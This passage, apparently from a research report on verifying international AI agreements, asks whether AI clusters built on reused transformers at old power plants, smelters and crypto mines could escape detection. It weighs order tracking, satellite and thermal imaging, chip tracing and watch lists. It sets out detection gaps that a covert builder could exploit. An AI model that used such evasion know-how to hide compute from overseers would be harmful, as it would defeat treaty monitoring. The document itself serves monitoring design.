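Together, these plants would need 572 turbines if each were 250 MW, or 2,860 if each were 50 MW. Each turbine's step-up transformer would be 294 MVA in the first case and about 59 MVA in the second. Switching to small turbines could therefore replace orders for large transformers with a larger number of orders for turbines.

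Developers are mostly buying turbines because they can't get enough power from the grid in time. Saving on transformers can't be the main motive. The EPRI manager put average turbine prices at about $3,000 per kilowatt, up from $2,000 six months earlier. At that price, 480 MW would cost $1.4 billion, more than twenty times the $66 million for four new transformers. Still, the 143 GW shows that a developer who orders no large transformer for a cluster may have placed a much bigger order elsewhere.

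RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks*, a summary of its June 2026 study, supports that conclusion. It describes an inventory of 220 components, 113 for supplying power through the grid and 107 for systems on the data center's side of the meter. The researchers scored the vulnerability of critical components using trade volatility, declining imports, the number of importers and the concentration of suppliers. Generation equipment, including gas turbines, was generally more vulnerable than transmission equipment, although large power transformers were among the most vulnerable transmission components. Off-grid projects still need many of the same parts as projects that use the grid.

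The study also estimated that by 2030, disruptions to key generation components for the grid could reduce available net capacity by roughly 7 to 31 percent, compared with a case without further delays. Battery disruptions could reduce effective on-site capacity by about 8 percent. These are illustrative national scenarios without probabilities, so they can't be used to predict how long one developer will wait. The scores also depend on customs codes, some of which combine several products. RAND recommends more detailed trade data on turbines and transformers, which would make the scores more reliable.

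### A 480 MW site under three assumptions

Suppose a developer commits to a 480 MW site in January 2027 and can finish the data halls by July 2028. A new substation built to the N-1 rule would need four 170 MVA transformers, which would arrive in June 2029 if delivery took Wood Mackenzie's average wait.

If the site already has four such transformers in good condition, the cluster can open in July 2028 without ordering new ones. An owner who expects to replace them after ten years would have to order by January 2036 if waits stay at today's average, or by July 2037 if waits return to the 2021 average of 50 weeks.

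If the site has only three transformers, they can carry 510 MVA, just enough for the full load. The developer orders a fourth as a spare and opens the cluster 11 months before it arrives. An observer who estimated the cluster's load from that order of one 170 MVA transformer, enough for about 162 MW, could underestimate it by two-thirds.

In the third case, the site has all four transformers, but a power company builds two 250 MW turbines to supply the extra demand. If it orders the turbines in January 2027 and waits five years, they arrive in January 2032. The step-up transformers aren't needed before then, so the company can order them as late as April 2029, nine months after the cluster opens. Existing power plants would have to supply the load for the first three and a half years.

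| Case | Large orders | Buyer | Order date | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New substation, for comparison | Four 170 MVA step-down transformers | Developer | January 2027 | June 2029 |
| Full reuse | Four 170 MVA replacements | Site owner | January 2036 to July 2037 | July 2038 |
| One added transformer | One 170 MVA step-down transformer | Developer | January 2027 | June 2029 |
| Replacement generation | Two 250 MW turbines | Power company | January 2027 | January 2032 |
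| Replacement generation | Two 294 MVA step-up transformers | Power company | April 2029 | January 2032 |

These dates depend on how long transformers take to deliver. With a rush order like Crane's, the added transformer would arrive in September 2028, only two months after the opening, while a four-year wait would delay it until January 2031. The table leaves out the replacements that the reused transformers in the last two cases would eventually need.

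### Spares, resale and the limits of an order book

Nobody has published a reliable count of spare or second-hand large transformers in the United States. ReliaMag found no public inventory even of those in service. In 2014 the Department of Energy estimated that the number in service could be in the tens of thousands.

A rough calculation shows why the second-hand market could matter. If the country has 20,000 large transformers and owners retire one in forty each year, 500 leave service annually. If a tenth of those could work elsewhere and average 150 MVA, they could carry about 7 GW of load. These shares are guesses. A second-hand transformer must also match the new site's voltages, and utilities facing the same long waits would compete for the good ones.

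Utilities keep spares to recover from failures, and some pool them. Grid Assurance, for instance, stores large transformers for its subscribers. NIAC proposed a virtual reserve of transformers in 2024, as Utility Dive reported, and RAND recommends that policymakers consider strategic reserves of critical components. A spare appears in the maker's records as an ordinary sale, perhaps many years before anyone installs it.

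The original manufacturer usually knows a transformer's first buyer, voltages and serial number. Later owners have bills of sale, and repair companies have test reports and refurbishment records. No public register connects these documents, and the manufacturer may learn of a resale only if the new owner asks for parts or service. Its order book doesn't show changes of ownership or competitors' sales.

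Published order books give much less detail than manufacturers' private records. Mint's *Power equipment makers struggle to keep pace with India’s data centre boom* reports that ABB India had ₹12,927 crore (about 129 billion rupees) of outstanding orders at the end of September, a fifth of them for data centers. That share indicates the industry's demand but doesn't identify any site. The Korean manufacturer Hyosung was more specific in September 2026, when it disclosed orders worth about $287 million from two large US technology companies, as Chen reports. If all the money went to transformers at Crane's estimated price, it would buy about 3,000 MVA, enough for 2.8 GW. The disclosure shows what kind of company ordered the equipment but not where it will go, and that much capacity could serve one campus or a dozen.

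Import statistics have a similar weakness. Digital Watch reports that US imports of Chinese "high-power transformers" rose from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025. The category almost certainly includes units much smaller than 100 MVA, because 8,000 transformers above that size would be a remarkably large addition to a national fleet in the tens of thousands.

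## Monitoring studies: what remains visible when no transformer is ordered

Inspectors couldn't find a cluster that runs on old transformers by checking manufacturers' orders, so they would need another method. It's hard to say how much this would weaken monitoring, because no published study appears to have measured how many clusters transformer orders would reveal, or how many ordinary factories and substations they would flag by mistake. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests monitoring purchases of equipment for building and running data centers as a way to find undeclared ones. *Compute at Scale* (2023), a survey of the data center industry, names power transformers among the specialized equipment that makes large data centers expensive.

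Much of the research on verifying AI agreements concerns sites that inspectors already know about. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme it describes would put monitoring hardware in data centers and run confidential checks at a separate facility that both sides trust. Such hardware can't help with a cluster that nobody has declared.

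### What images showed at Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two large sites with public statements about them. The sites are a 100 MW data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and Colossus, xAI's cluster in a former appliance factory in Memphis.

Khazna, the developer at Ajman, announced on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground. An image from the day before shows disturbed soil and the outline of the site, so this was accurate. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but the foundations were still unfinished on April 3, and the metal framing was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It first promised to open by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 as the completion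 date for the initial phase.

An image from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards at Ajman. An analyst could not have told from the image that the building would be a data center.

Colossus has three substations. The local utility had published capacities for two of them, 8 MW and a planned 150 MW. The third looked about as large as the 150 MW one, so the analyst estimated 150 MW for it too, which matched the utility's later announcement. This worked because the utility had published a figure for a similar substation next door. An inspector looking at a smelter's fifty-year-old substation has no such figure for comparison, and the substation would look much the same whether its transformers were supplying 480 MW or nothing.

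In spring 2025, aerial photographs of the Memphis site showed 35 gas turbines where, according to the study, xAI had been offered permits for 15. Residents complained, and xAI began removing the extra turbines. A satellite image from October shows 12, within the 15 that regulators had by then approved.

The Federation of American Scientists concludes that satellite images are good for following data center construction but poorly suited to finding unknown data centers or monitoring finished ones. A substation near a data hall may serve another customer, and substations in hot countries are often indoors. Reuse makes these weaknesses matter more, because a developer who takes over an old building and its substation clears less land and builds less high-voltage equipment, which leaves less change for an analyst to notice.

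### How much an open search finds

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the best available measurement of how much a public search can find. The group looks for AI data centers in news reports, company statements, other databases and satellite images, then uses permits and more images to estimate their size. It estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten used the group's data and got a much lower figure, 15 percent of 20.2 million AI chips, but they counted chips instead of computing capacity and probably used an earlier, smaller version of the database.

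Neither percentage is the chance of finding a secret cluster, because Epoch AI relied heavily on company announcements and didn't try to find every site. Most sites in its database are in the United States, and many data centers below 100 MW are missing. A hidden 300 MW cluster abroad could be much harder to find than 46 percent suggests, or easier for an intelligence agency with better images and its own sources.

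Koopmanschap and Barten also describe a test of a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that detects data centers in satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Cooling equipment probably explains much of the difference. A 10 MW data center can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, and very few commercial buildings that small have cooling towers. A 1 MW data center has chillers that look like those on a hotel or hospital.

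The test doesn't show that inspectors could find every cluster above 10 MW, because it is a single study and Clymer's sample wasn't made up of sites whose owners were trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if owners deliberately concealed their clusters, nobody could rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The average cryptocurrency mine in the upper scenario has room for 52,000 H100s, which is within that range, while a 480 MW site has room for 366,000, well above it.

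A program that recognizes data centers would also find many ordinary ones. *Compute at Scale* estimated that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide were above 10 MW in 2023 and that few of them held much AI hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others.

### What remains at a reused site

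Nearly all the electricity that a cluster uses turns into heat, however old the transformers are, so cooling equipment is the best physical evidence at most reused sites. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers in an image of a Google building in Omaha and estimated their capacity at 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit stated. At about 30 MW per tower, a 480 MW site would need 13 to 16 towers.

Estimates of this kind are usually less accurate. Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 about 80 percent of the time, so one for a 480 MW site could easily come out at 340 or 670 MW. That is still accurate enough to tell a large cluster from a warehouse. The method doesn't work for some standard Amazon buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside. At a retired power plant, an analyst also has to work out whether an old cooling tower is back in use.

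Thermal images could help there, since a working data center may stay within a narrow range of temperatures day and night. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates this method as highly feasible within a year. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take thermal images at 3.5-meter resolution, which the Federation of American Scientists expects to be fine enough for individual buildings. The federation's own study used only ordinary images, so it did not test thermal imaging.

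| Evidence | At a site with a new substation | At a fully reused site | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformer order | Yes | No | May not name the site |
| High-voltage construction | New yard and lines | Little or none | Nearby yards may serve others |
| Building work | Cleared land, foundations, roofs | Possibly only alterations | Looks like other industrial work |
| Cooling | Grows with the load | Grows with the load | Not always visible outside |
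| Backup generators and air permits | Usually | Usually | Some large sites install few |
| Power flow | New load | Load returns, continues or rises | Needs data from the utility or plant |
| Grid agreement | New request | Transfer or revision | May be closed to the public |
| Chip deliveries | Yes | Yes | Often show the owner but not the location |

Backup generators are weaker evidence of a data center's load than they used to be. Local governments in the United States often publish air permits for diesel generators, and analysts have relied on the generators' total capacity to estimate a site's load. But Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centers increasingly install much less backup than their peak load. Hawesville is an extreme case, with 10 MW of emergency generation and a contract for 482 MW.

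Power flow data are most informative at sites that should draw almost no power. A closed coal plant needs a few megawatts at most for lighting and security, so a steady draw of 300 MW would be very hard to explain. At a plant that still operates, a data center behind the meter reduces what the plant sends to the grid, but an inspector needs generation records to distinguish that reduction from a generator running at part load. An off-grid site doesn't appear in any utility's data, though it still needs fuel.

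Chip records may matter more than any of this. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips can be traced to the company that owns them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If those were H100s, they would need about 1.3 GW. The upper scenario for the United States has 9.8 GW of reusable capacity, so a covert builder would run out of untraced chips long before running out of old transformers.

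However, an inspector can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is, and a government could take over chips from a company with good records. *Introducing Plan A*, which describes a proposed deal between the United States and China, cites a more optimistic estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips by finding the giant data centers and following customer records to the rest. Out of 20.2 million chips, the missing 1.5 percent would be about 300,000, enough for a 400 MW cluster of H100s. The estimate assumes that both governments force companies to cooperate.

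### Commercial sites and state projects

A commercial cluster is hard to keep secret because its owner needs investors, customers, permits and a power contract. Public filings already give the load at Hawesville and Susquehanna, so the lack of a transformer order would make almost no difference to an inspector there.

A state project could lack all of these records. A government may own the power plant, the grid and the company that installs the chips, and it may classify the permits. Epoch AI notes that even for ordinary sites, permit availability varies across the United States and especially between countries. Substations are also harder to assess in China, where they are often inside buildings.

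Most of the methods that still work don't need the host country's permission. Satellites can photograph a site from outside the country, while aircraft need access to its airspace and power monitoring usually needs a utility's help. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, adds sales records, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. It argues that even a classified program will probably have bought its chips through channels that investigators can trace at some point. It acknowledges that governments may not be able to gather intelligence on work inside a rival's military facilities, so it offers whistleblowers protection.

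Inspections would settle many of these cases if they took place. Under the draft treaty, challenge inspections need the approval of a council that initially consists of the United States and China and acts by consensus, so either country might be able to block an inspection on its own territory. Monitoring in the two countries that matter most would then have to rely mainly on satellite images and chip records.

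### A watch list of reusable sites

A large cluster that reuses existing transformers can be built only where they already stand, mostly at power plants, heavy industry and cryptocurrency mines, whereas a new data center can go on almost any large piece of land near a transmission line. Inspectors could therefore list the places with such transformers and check them regularly. This would also avoid the main weakness of satellite images, which is that analysts have to find each site from scratch.

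The list of US sites to monitor would be manageable. If retired coal plants averaged 500 MW, the 87 GW retired since 2017 would amount to about 175 plants. Adding the 137 cryptocurrency mines EIA has identified and around ten closed smelters gives roughly 320 sites. At $1,000 per high-resolution image, imaging every site monthly would cost about $3.8 million a year.

Arms control inspectors have handled lists of this length before. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the START I nuclear treaty involved hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities.

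The harder problem is that many of these sites are busy for other reasons. Suppose one of the 320 sites has a hidden cluster, and analysts have a 90 percent chance of flagging it and a 20 percent chance of flagging each of the others. They would flag about 64 sites without a cluster, so inspectors would have to visit about 65 sites for a 90 percent chance of finding the cluster. That seems feasible in a country that admits inspectors. Without visits, a flag would be weak evidence, since only about one in 70 would be correct.

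How well the list works depends on the kind of site:

- Closed plants and smelters should be quiet, so steady heat or a large load would stand out. Many are construction sites, though, because developers are adding gas turbines, solar farms or batteries, or just demolishing the old buildings. Analysts would have to follow each project until they could see what it was.

- At a working smelter, one more load inside the fence might not be noticeable in the utility's data. But inspectors could compare electricity with output. At 13.5 megawatt-hours per ton, a 770 MW smelter that diverted 154 MW to computers would make about 100,000 tons less aluminum a year. This check needs honest production figures or a count of shipments.

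- Cryptocurrency mines are the worst case. They are full of computers, they run hot and they draw steady power, up to 500 MW at a single site. They also have no physical product to weigh. The more elaborate cooling of AI servers may show from above, but confirming a suspicion would probably take an inspection or delivery records.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes the general point that images are most useful together with inspections of suspect sites. It also recommends that inspectors check a facility's design for hidden rooms, including during construction, as they do in nuclear safeguards. An old factory would be harder to check this way than a new data center, because its drawings may be decades out of date.

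No watch list would be complete, because it would miss second-hand transformers that an owner had moved elsewhere. Adding every operating power plant would make the list much longer, and it would also have to cover other countries. China's smelters alone would add about 80 sites, nearly all in use, if they produced an average of 500,000 tons a year each. The argument that reuse makes the search easier is therefore fairly strong for closed American plants, but much weaker for places where a large load is normal.

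### How much detection reuse could cost

An invented example shows how much detection depends on the other methods. Suppose tracking transformer orders reveals 60 percent of the sites that place them, and a second method, such as satellite images, reveals 50 percent of all sites. If the two methods are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent, of the sites with an order. Inspectors then detect 80 percent of sites with an order and 50 percent of those without one. If half of all sites reuse equipment and order no transformer, inspectors detect 65 percent of sites overall.

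In general,

detection = q + (1 − r) × t × (1 − q),

where q is the share of sites that the second method reveals, t the share of ordering sites that orders reveal, and r the share of sites that place no order. Reuse lowers detection by r × t × (1 − q), so it does less harm when the second method is better. With half of sites reusing equipment, raising q from 50 to about 71 percent would bring the average back to 80 percent.

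Half is a high share for ordinary commercial construction, because the upper scenario for reusable capacity equals only a fifth of the new data center load projected for 2030. At that share (r = 20 percent), detection is 74 percent.

Assuming that the two methods are independent is generous, because the same publicity often helps both. Talen's announcement of the Susquehanna substations named the supplier and also gave satellite analysts a place to look. A secretive project could be missed by both methods. Suppose the second method finds 70 percent of the sites that orders reveal but only 20 percent of those that orders miss. It still finds half of all sites with orders, but the two methods together find 68 percent, instead of the 80 percent they would find if they were independent.

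With success rates of 60 percent for order records and 50 percent for the second method, the two together could find anywhere from 60 percent of sites to all of them. They find only 60 percent if every site the second method finds already appears in the order records, and all of them if each method finds every site the other misses. To work out the combined rate, inspectors would need to know how many sites both methods find.

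| Assumption | Sites with an order | Sites without an order | Average if half reuse equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent methods | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Methods tend to find the same sites | 68% | 50% | 59% |
| Complete overlap | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Each method covers the other's misses | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Independent, but images work less well at reused sites | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Independent, with a watch list that works well | 80% | 70% | 75% |

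The last two rows change only the second method's success rate at reused sites. Images might reveal just 30 percent of these sites because there is less construction to see, while a good watch list might raise the figure to 70 percent. Nobody has measured either effect. The average differs by 20 percentage points between the two rows, more than the 15 points lost when half of sites stop placing orders.

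The average is also valid only if owners reuse equipment for reasons unrelated to secrecy. That is a reasonable assumption for commercial developers, who mainly want to open sooner. For a state project that avoided ordering a transformer to stay hidden, an inspector should plan around the figure for sites without an order, which is 50 percent in the original example and could be lower.
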